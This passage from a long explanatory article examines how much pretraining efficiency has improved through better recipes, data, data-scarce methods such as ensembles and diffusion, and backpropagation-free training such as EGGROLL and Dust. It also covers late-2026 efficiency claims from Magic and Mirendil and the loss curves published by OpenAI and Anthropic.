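These two groups kept the training text fixed, while Patel and Han tested combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

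They searched for the best split between parameters and text at each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so their 3.7-fold gain from recipes excludes the Chinchilla correction. That gain is 1.24-fold per year, compared with 1.51-fold per year for the 12.0-fold gain from text.

Patel and Han measured a combined gain from recipes and text of 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give about 44-fold, so these gains overlap too. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding them explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both findings can be true, since scores don't rise evenly with compute.

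The newer text collections must have helped mainly because their text was more useful for the chosen tests, not because there was more of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion.

### Why the share for data is uncertain

Those tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse on them than models trained on the older OpenWebText. A test of programming might well have reversed that order. Part of the 12-fold gain therefore reflects how closely the newer text resembles the benchmarks.

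Measuring loss instead would avoid some of this problem, but loss and benchmark scores can favour different methods. In one comparison in *ArchSpace* (2026), all the pretraining runs ended within 1% of the lowest loss, yet the recipe with the lowest loss did not get the best benchmark score.

Other evidence suggests a smaller gain from data. Gundlach notes that Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer text, while OpenAI had used about 100 billion. But OpenAI repeated its text many times, which is a training choice rather than a property of the text. Gundlach suspects that better text quality alone gave only a two- to fourfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a large comparison in which one carefully filtered collection gave a tenfold gain, while most common web collections were within threefold of one another.

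Filtering may help large models less. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost everything. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large developer may have to repeat it more often. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that not filtering at all is best when there is enough compute.

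Comparisons of published models can't separate the effect of better methods from that of different training data. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as a sign that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and only retraining one of the models on another's data would distinguish them.

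The boundary between data and algorithms is also unclear. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues from experience in the field that better data mattered more than most other improvements, and that even the switch to reinforcement learning on checkable problems depended on the right datasets. Another of Byrnes's readers argued the opposite, saying that those datasets would have been useless without the algorithm and that better algorithms produce better synthetic text. When two changes only work together, an experiment can measure their joint effect, but how to divide the credit is partly a matter of definition.

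### Changes that make large runs possible

A method can be important even if it saves no compute in a small model. Patel and Han write that better recipes mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. As networks grow, gradients can explode or vanish, chips can run out of memory, and moving data between chips can take too long. Better normalization and starting weights address the gradient problem, and software such as FlashAttention helps with the other two.

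Gundlach and colleagues say that several methods they tested saved few FLOPs but made training more stable. Experiments on a 3.6-million-parameter model can't show the full value of that stability, because the older method may work well at that size but fail in a large run. In that case, the compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated, since no amount of extra compute would let the older method match the newer one.

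There is a similar gap in the evidence on long inputs. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and they expect the value of rotary embeddings to depend on passage length. Byrnes puts methods for handling long texts in a separate category, which he considers very important but can't quantify.

### Two overall assessments

Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He counts mixture-of-experts models and optimizers, but not data, software or post-training. He checked the guess against nanochat, a model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The saving of about 600-fold could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware,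 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software. But he chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience training language models.

One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of more than forty innovations, and listed methods from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. A coauthor replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023, and that Muon and many of the other methods listed came later.

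Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the statistical study that produced the eight-month halving time, accepts much of the criticism. He now thinks that better data and a few scale-dependent innovations explain a large part of the measured progress. His best guess is still that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His estimate is far above Byrnes's 30%, but it includes data and post-training, and it describes capability instead of loss.

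Ho is not sure that the explanations are right. Tenfold yearly progress implies a millionfold difference in training efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Scale-dependent methods also can't easily explain why models improved so much during 2025, when training compute grew little. He thinks better data is a more likely reason.

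### What is left for training an unchanged transformer

Most of the 3,360-fold gain came from architecture. Gundlach and colleagues also tested changes to training and found that better schedules saved less than 5%. AdamW's 1.67-fold gain over SGD does not count as an improvement in training transformers, because they have used Adam from the start and the team found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW.

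The remaining gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and text. This made training about 1.6 times as efficient for a model like GPT-3, and would have made it up to 3.7 times as efficient for a developer who had followed OpenAI's rule exactly with 2023 compute. Muon, which came later, adds perhaps another factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Together these changes make training about two to six times as efficient.

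Patel and Han's result allows for a somewhat larger gain. If their whole 3.7-fold gain from recipes came from training rather than architecture, combining it with the largest estimate for the division of compute would give a gain of about 14-fold before Muon. This is unlikely, because their recipes included several of the architectural changes that helped in the other experiments. But none of these studies could detect a training method that helps only in runs far larger than 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

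## 2025–2026: training with scarce data, and training without backpropagation

Most of the gains so far are savings in compute, and the measurements usually assume that a developer has all the text a run needs. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers studied how good a model could become on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They matched the results of standard training with a fifth to a tenth of the text, but used far more compute. Others trained transformers without backpropagation. This works on small models, but in ordinary pretraining it still takes much more compute than backpropagation.

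### Why repeating text stops helping

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by 3%, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the first few extra passes over web text are almost as good as new text, but later ones add little.

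A model can predict a new passage only by using patterns it learned elsewhere. When it trains on the same passage again, it can also lower its loss by memorizing the passage, which doesn't help it predict unseen text. With enough repetition, the model overfits, meaning that its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on held-out text starts to rise.

Kim and colleagues trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. As they added passes over this data, the held-out loss of a model with 300 million parameters fell at first and then rose. Even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had assumed in their formula that extra passes never raise the loss, but they had excluded most of the overfitted runs from the data they used to fit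 it.

### Thirty times more weight decay

Stronger weight decay can limit overfitting. As the decay shrinks the weights, training keeps restoring those that encode a pattern found in many passages, but it reinforces a detail from a single passage only once per pass, so the decay should mainly remove memorized details. The usual value, 0.1, goes back to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on far more text with little repetition, so overfitting was less of a concern.

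Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of settings at each model size:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes over the text | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were always better, even at 140 times the size that the Chinchilla ratio recommends for so little text. The losses followed

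L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, going from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.14, and an infinitely large model would gain only another 0.04. So Kim and colleagues compared methods by their limits, such as the 3.43 here, instead of by their loss at a given level of compute.

### Several models instead of one larger model

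Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble, a group of models that make a joint prediction, and averaged the models' output scores. The models trained on the same text, but each started from different weights and received the passages in a different order. Averaging the scores is equivalent to multiplying the models' probabilities for each token, taking the nth root for n models, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

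Suppose two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.5. One gives the two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The combined probabilities are 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. Neither model is better than the other, but the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59 because they make different mistakes.

As Kim and colleagues added more 300-million-parameter models to an ensemble, its loss approached a limit of 3.34. Three models were enough to beat 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. Settings that caused slightly too much overfitting in a single model worked better for a large ensemble. With more passes over the data and less weight decay, the ensemble's limit fell to 3.27.

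Their best recipe increases both the number of models and the size of each. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this recipe's limit, even with unlimited compute. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. They also distilled an ensemble of eight models into one with 300 million parameters, so a developer does not have to run all eight after training. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and still beat 3.43.

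This method uses more compute so that it needs less text, which makes sense only when new text is unavailable or expensive. Training one 300-million-parameter model for 16 passes takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. With plenty of text, the same compute could train a 220-million-parameter model on 4.4 billion distinct tokens, 22 times as many, and that model would almost certainly reach a lower loss.

Specialized text is often scarce. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical web pages, and an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat the usual method trained on all 73 billion. They reported that the ensemble needed 17.5 times less data. They ran the usual method with settings from the dataset's makers, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

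It is less certain that a leading developer would save as much on general text. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the benefit persists with more data, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 75,000 times as many tokens as they used in their main experiments.

### The Slowrun contest and scientific data

Q Labs, a small research laboratory, turned the same question into a contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Contestants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and as much time and compute as they like, and the lowest held-out loss wins. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, text is plentiful and the aim is to train quickly.

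In March 2026, Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, all trained on the same 100 million tokens, together matched a standard model trained on a billion. Even one pass over the data would take the ten models about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, whereas a model sized by the Chinchilla ratio for a billion tokens needs only about 3 × 10¹⁷. A later method called q0, in which models also learn from one another, raised the reported gain to 12.9-fold.

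Satheesh and colleagues, also at Q Labs, tried a similar approach on molecules, DNA and crystal structures, all written as sequences of characters. They divided one training run into 64 cycles instead of training many models separately. In each cycle the learning rate started high, which moved the weights away from their previous solution, and then fell. They saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle and later averaged the copies' predictions. On molecules, single copies levelled off at a loss of about 0.600, while averaging all 64 copies' predictions lowered it to 0.5935. Ordinary training with well-tuned repetition reached 0.6095.

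They estimate that the established methods would need up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. However, they also changed the architecture. Their molecular model has 12 different blocks of layers but runs ten of them three times, which adds computation per token without adding weights that could be used to memorize the data. Removing one component at a time showed that this looping and the averaging of copies accounted for most of the gain. The gain from training alone is therefore smaller than these estimates.

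### Diffusion models and repeated text

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change the training objective. A diffusion language model learns by predicting hidden tokens, as BERT does, but the share hidden varies at random from almost none to all. To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps. The training program hides different tokens each time a passage repeats, so the model gets a new exercise. There are 184,756 ways to hide half of a 20-token passage, whereas predicting it from left to right is the same exercise every time.

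Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2025 that diffusion language models kept improving over many more passes through the same text than ordinary language models did, and eventually overtook them when text was scarce. Ordinary models were still better when compute was the main limit.

The ordinary models may have overfitted because they had too little protection against it. Kim and colleagues' results lend this some support, since they found that the usual weight decay was far too weak for repeated text. Later in 2025, Zitian Gao and colleagues found that most of diffusion's advantage came from hiding tokens at random, and that dropout and weight decay gave similar gains. Diffusion models do seem to tolerate repetition well, but it is unclear how much of their lead would remain against an ordinary model with well-chosen settings.

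### Estimating the gradient by trial and error

Backpropagation requires calculating how each step of the network responds to a small change, which rules out steps such as calling an external program. It also takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store intermediate results. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) estimate that training the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B takes about 600 gigabytes with backpropagation and Adam. Methods that only run the network forward need about 60 gigabytes, roughly the size of the weights.

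Evolution strategies are a family of such methods. The program adds random noise to the weights, measures the loss, and repeats this with different noise. With N tries, it estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1/N)·Σ v_i·[L(w + σ·v_i) − L(w)]/σ

where v_i is the noise in try i and σ is its size. Noise that raised the loss a lot gets a large weight in the average, and the program then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

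Suppose a network has two weights and the true gradient is (3, −1). A small step of size σ along (1, 1) changes the loss by 2σ, and one along (1, −1) changes it by 4σ. Dividing each change by σ and multiplying it by its direction gives (2, 2) and (4, −4), and their average is the true gradient, (3, −1).

Two tries are enough here because there are only two weights. If a network has d weights and the estimate uses N tries with random noise, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(N/(N+d)). With 100 million weights and 10,000 tries, the cosine is about 0.01, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. Each try also takes at least one forward pass, whereas backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch using about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

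### EGGROLL makes each try cheaper

Evolution strategies used to be slow on large networks partly because every try needed a full set of random changes. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means 16.8 million random numbers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, which builds each change from two thin matrices:

E = A·Bᵀ/√r

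If r is 1, A and B have only 8,192 entries in total. The chip can also do the main multiplication by the original weights in one efficient batch, then add a small correction for each try. This made training billion-parameter models with many tries per step about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. The comparison was not with backpropagation.

Averaging many changes, each with a very simple structure, produces a more complex one. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simplified model of the loss, using such simple changes adds only 0.098% to the estimate's variance for layers 4,096 units wide. EGGROLL greatly reduces the computation needed for each try, but it still needs a very large number of tries.

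Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies, with up to 1,048,576 tries per step, to train a small recurrent language model that uses only integer arithmetic. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation. But the two networks had different designs, and the transformer was trained with SGD, which works poorly on transformers. The experiment shows that evolution strategies can train a network that would be awkward to train with backpropagation, but not that they save compute.

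Post-training may be a better use for training without backpropagation, since it starts from a model that already works, and a reward for a final answer is only one number per attempt. Sarkar and colleagues found EGGROLL competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Kaya and Hashemi then reduced the number of evaluations for each random change from two to one. In tests at equal running time on models of up to 14 billion parameters, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

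In pretraining, EGGROLL may not be the best method of its kind. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) compared methods on a model with 8.44 million parameters, allowing each 150 GPU-hours. EGGROLL reached a loss of 2.21 nats per byte, while an older method based on random changes reached 2.00 to 2.11. Splitting the model into two LSTMs that trained separately lowered the loss to 1.76, because the noise in one no longer disturbed the measurements for the other.

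### How Dust works

*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that adds noise to the signals inside a transformer instead of to its weights. Most of a transformer's weights are in layers that multiply an incoming vector by a matrix W, giving the output y_t = W·x_t for the token at position t.

The program first runs the network normally and records the loss at each token. It then runs the network again, adding separate random noise a_t to the layer's output at every token:

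y_t → y_t + σ·a_t

Next, it compares the losses. Noise at one token can affect later predictions too, because attention passes information forward. The credit for the noise at position t therefore includes later improvements, with less weight on more distant ones:

r_t = c_t + γ·c_{t+1} + γ²·c_{t+2} + …

Here c is the fall in loss at each position, and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.02 at the token itself, falls by 0.04 at the next and rises by 0.01 at the one after, the credit is 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.0375.

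The program repeats this with new noise and averages the noise vectors, each multiplied by its credit. This average is an estimate of how the layer's output should change to lower the loss. Multiplying it by the layer's input, x_t, gives the change needed in each weight, and an ordinary optimizer such as SGD or AdamW then updates the weights.

This greatly reduces the number of directions to search. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has about a million weights, but its output for each token has only 1,024 numbers. Each token also gets its own noise, so one forward pass through thousands of tokens tests thousands of random changes. Dahal and colleagues call these tokens a "virtual population".

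Dust tests different types of layer separately, because changing every layer at once would make it hard to tell which noise had helped, and it reuses stored results from the normal run, according to 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. For layers inside the attention step, it gives credit to noise that moves the step's output in a direction already estimated to be helpful. Backpropagation would calculate exactly how changes to these layers affect that output, instead of measuring the effect by experiment.

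### Dust's results and cost

The transformers in the Dust experiments had 2 million to 243 million parameters and trained on at most 20 million tokens. Dust with 64 random draws did better than EGGROLL with 16,384 tries. Dahal and colleagues estimate from extrapolated curves that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a version of EGGROLL for transformers when training on a million tokens or more.

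Contrary to the usual argument about noise, larger models also did not need more draws. The 243-million-parameter model beat the 2-million-parameter one at most population sizes. Dust's estimates moved closer to the true gradient with more draws, and they stayed close in tests on models trained on up to a billion tokens. Those tests checked the direction of the gradient, so they are not evidence that anyone has trained a model with Dust on that many tokens.

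Dust needs much more compute than backpropagation. If each of 64 draws took one full forward pass, a training step would need over 20 times as much compute as with backpropagation. The real ratio depends on how much the program can reuse and how many types of layer it tests separately. 机器之心 reports that Dahal and colleagues think Dust would have to use several orders of magnitude less compute before it could replace backpropagation.

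They also report that Dust sometimes reached a lower loss than backpropagation. 机器之心 notes that some of these cases come from fitted curves rather than completed runs. It also describes an outside replication by SOTAAZ Lab. Using SGD and a single pass over the text, the lab roughly reproduced the published results but found only a small difference between the two methods. Backpropagation was clearly ahead once the lab gave it a better optimizer or let it train for more passes, and it used far less compute.

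Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) acknowledges that Dust matches backpropagation with SGD but trails it with AdamW. Q Labs argues that search will win in the long run as compute gets cheaper, just as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, overtook a version that had started from human games. The Dust experiments test this argument only weakly, because Dust still estimates a gradient and follows it. In an ordinary transformer, backpropagation supplies the exact gradient for each batch, so Dust can reach a lower loss only if the errors in its estimate help, for example by preventing overfitting.

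### A contest without backpropagation

Q Labs also started a contest, called Noise, to improve on Dust. Contestants train a transformer with 37.7 million parameters on up to 10 million tokens, in at most one pass and without backpropagation. Dust with AdamW reached a held-out loss of 4.167 in 1.76 hours.

Within ten days, contestants had cut the time needed to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds. On the track without a time limit, they had lowered the loss to 3.676, below the 3.769 that backpropagation reaches with Adam. But Q Labs notes that backpropagation still reaches a lower loss when it uses the same optimizer as the winning entry.

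The largest advance on both tracks came from replacing random noise with a systematic set of changes. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the earlier example are the smallest such set, and they recover the gradient exactly because they are perpendicular. Other entries used a better optimizer, faster software or several GPUs working in parallel, so the roughly 4,000-fold speedup is not a 4,000-fold saving in compute.

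The contest is also tiny, since training this model with backpropagation takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than 0.5% of the compute used for the three-minute NanoGPT record. Q Labs says most of the new records refined earlier ones and suited this one setting. It decided to raise the limit to 30 million tokens, and expects larger models to need more fundamental changes.

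## Late 2026: developers report large gains in pretraining

Most of the evidence so far comes from small experiments or comparisons of published models, because leading developers rarely disclose how efficiently they train. Between September and early December 2026, several companies disclosed more. Magic, a startup that builds programming models, matched a leading open model with about a fiftieth of the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of successive models. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but the published figures can't show how much of the fall came from better training methods.

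### Magic's fiftyfold saving

The main comparison in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, published on 8 September 2026, is with DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, which Magic matched using about 50 times fewer FLOPs, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. Magic used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, which implies about 8 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's model. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run with ten times more compute, which produced a model with a lower loss than any open base model Magic tested. Magic estimates that reaching the same loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

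To measure the gain, Magic trained four models, each with about ten times the compute of the one before, and fitted a scaling law to their losses. It then used the scaling law to calculate how much compute its recipe would need to match each rival's loss, and divided the rival's training compute by this amount. It measured loss in bits per byte of text, so differences between tokenizers don't distort the comparison.

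The main tests used code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. The code came from Magic's own codebase and from private codebases it had acquired from other startups. The papers were recent and had few citations. For the mathematical reasoning, Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K2, wrote step-by-step solutions to private problems, and Magic kept the solutions with correct answers. Magic also discarded test documents that closely resembled its training data or shared a 96-character passage with it. It used different software to extract the test text and the training text, because a model can learn the quirks of an extraction program.

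The table gives Magic's compute-equivalent gain over four open models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The last four rows divide the research papers by subject.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| All research papers | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
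| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 26 | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 16 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, checked the open models' scores with its own software. This was useful because Magic had found faults in some widely used programs for running these models. Fireworks did not check Magic's own model or compute.

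### Why the gain varies so much

Magic's gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on mathematics solutions. A better optimizer would probably help with all kinds of text, so the wide range suggests that the choice of training data matters a great deal. Magic wants its models to be good at programming and AI research, and its lead on papers is largest for those in computer science.

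The open models differ from one another in a similar way. Nemotron and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same loss on code, at 0.203 and 0.202 bits per byte, and on research papers, at 0.406 and 0.404. But on the mathematics solutions Nemotron's loss is lower, at 0.619 against DeepSeek's 0.678. NVIDIA may have trained on more text of this kind, which would explain why Magic's gain over Nemotron is only 15-fold on the mathematics solutions.

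Small differences in loss also greatly change the estimated gain. When Magic increased its compute tenfold in the last step, its loss on private code fell only from 0.202 to 0.194. If training text slightly better suited to this test had brought DeepSeek's loss to 0.194 too, Magic's estimated gain would have been about 5-fold instead of 48-fold.

Magic also tested its models' knowledge in 167 domains. For these tests, another developer's model reworded or summarized the documents, so that a model could not do well just by reciting memorized passages. The domains include some that Magic gave low priority when it chose its training data, such as local news, sports and facts about notable people. Magic tracks these to see how much its focus on programming weakens its models in other areas. A recipe chosen for code is most likely to lose its advantage in these low-priority domains, and the fiftyfold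 figure does not cover them.

The division of compute between parameters and text may explain another part of the gain. Patel and Han note that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Suppose a model trains on k times the best number of tokens per parameter. If the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula both equal α, the model needs more compute than a well-balanced one with the same loss, by a factor of

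[(k^(α/2) + k^(−α/2))/2]^(2/α)

With α = 0.36, close to the corrected values, the factor is 1.6 for k = 10 and 5.6 for k = 100. The formula describes ordinary transformers, so it is only a rough guide for mixture-of-experts models. But if DeepSeek trained far past the best ratio and Magic did not, a factor of several in the difference would arise because DeepSeek wanted a model that was cheaper to run. DeepSeek could save that compute without any new method.

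### Tens of small improvements

Magic attributes its progress to "tens of changes across model architecture, optimizer, training objective, and data curation", whose effects multiplied. No single change needs to be large, since thirty improvements of 14% each would multiply to a roughly 50-fold gain.

Before looking for efficiency gains, Magic had to stop its larger training runs from failing. It needed low-precision arithmetic that trained models as well as 32-bit arithmetic did, correct rules for adjusting settings as models grew, and reliable software. Much of this work was finding bugs.

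Magic also tried ideas on the NanoGPT speedrun, where tests are quick, but many that improved tiny models did not improve large ones. This fits Gundlach's suspicion that some speedrun gains don't carry over to larger models. Magic also found that it could remove some standard features of language models without harming performance at large scale.

The fiftyfold gain is much larger than the two- to sixfold gain from training an unchanged transformer better. However, it reflects changes in architecture and data as well as training methods, and separating their effects would take experiments that undo one change at a time. It is also a gain over particular open models, whose developers may already have better recipes.

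### Kimi K3 and Mirendil-Base

Newer models from large developers have narrowed the gap. Based on the developers' own reports, Magic puts the compute efficiency of Kimi K3 at 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, and that of Meta's Muse Spark at 3.3 times that of K2. The technical reports on the two Kimi models appeared about a year apart, so the 2.5-fold gain is close to the yearly rates in the statistical studies.

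On Magic's three main tests, its training was 31 to 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Dividing by 2.5, Moonshot's gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, gives an advantage of about 12 to 23 times over Kimi K3. This estimate is rough because Moonshot and Magic measured their gains on different text, but an advantage of that size would be unusually large.

Mirendil, another startup, announced a base model for code on 22 October. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that one researcher working with AI agents trained the model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of compute. The project used only public data, mainly from GitHub and web pages, with no distillation or synthetic text. AI agents did more than 99% of the programming, experiments and debugging, while the researcher chose the direction, checked results and made the main decisions.

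On seven code repositories that were not in its training data, Mirendil-Base had the second-best average, behind Kimi K3. It beat DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, GLM-5.3 and a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Two larger versions were still in training, one 80% complete and the other 19%.

Mirendil's result gives only a rough idea of its compute efficiency. At the price Magic paid, DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute would cost about $25 million. If the two startups count costs in the same way, Mirendil reached a better score on code for less than half that amount. But Mirendil trained a specialized model, so it could put more of its compute into code. The project is better evidence that AI agents can do most of the engineering in a large training run.

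### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's base models in the company's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to support a proposal that developers agree on limits for this measure. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the first three values in the table below, and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives the last. The other columns are calculated from these values.

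| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.1 | 48% |

These losses are far below the 3.28 of the NanoGPT speedrun, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary web pages. (The typical probability is e raised to minus the loss, which is a geometric average.)

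Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

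The ratio is uncertain partly because the earlier slope is so small. Between GPT-3.5 and the break, the first line falls by only about 0.07 or 0.08. The actual loss had already fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it can hardly have kept falling at a steady rate after that. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Leaving out GPT-3.5 could therefore change the estimated acceleration considerably.

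### Larger runs after a pause

GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, is an exception to the flat trend. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. Part of the 2026 decline in loss therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached with a larger model.

OpenAI had meanwhile used less compute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was focusing on post-training a smaller model. A smaller pretraining run would tend to have a higher loss even if OpenAI's methods were improving. When OpenAI returned to larger runs, the loss would fall quickly.

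Replying to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that this pause explains much of the curve. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while gaining access to much more compute. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could do several larger training runs in quick succession. gw guesses that five or six months passed between the first of the new base models, code-named Spud, and the base model of GPT-6.2. Outside estimates are that the largest runs take three to four months, so that would be enough time for another run.

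### A backlog of research

The pause may also have delayed better training methods. gw notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports a similar comment by Brockman about GPT-5.5. When that model was released, Pachocki called recent AI progress "surprisingly slow" and expected significant improvements in the short term.

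If OpenAI held back two years of improvements and then used them together, the curve would show a sudden gain even though the research had advanced steadily. At a typical rate of 2.5-fold per year, two years of unused progress would make the next model about six times as compute-efficient. The gain would be real, but it would appear on the curve when OpenAI first used the methods rather than when it discovered them. Extending the slope from 2026 into later years would then be a mistake, because the held-back improvements would already have been used.

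Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer, Kaplan, published on 4 December, gives some support to the explanation that the sharp break in OpenAI's curve came largely from OpenAI's own pause. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss was fairly flat, while Anthropic's kept falling. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test texts, so the loss values themselves can't be compared.

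gw does not claim that the explanation is certainly right, only that METR should have treated it as the default. That seems reasonable. It accounts for the flat stretch as well as the later fall, and it relies on events that people outside OpenAI knew about before the company published its curve. But it combines larger runs with better methods, and the loss curve cannot show how much each contributed.

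### Help from AI agents

AI systems may also have helped researchers find better methods. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. It also reports that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, contributed to insights about pretraining.

These dates make AI assistance a better explanation for the later part of the fall than for its beginning. The break comes in February, before the agents reached even 23% in OpenAI's figures. A model released in February also depends on experiments and design choices from earlier months, when the agents were weaker. GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model could have benefited much more. Pachocki himself says a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to them.

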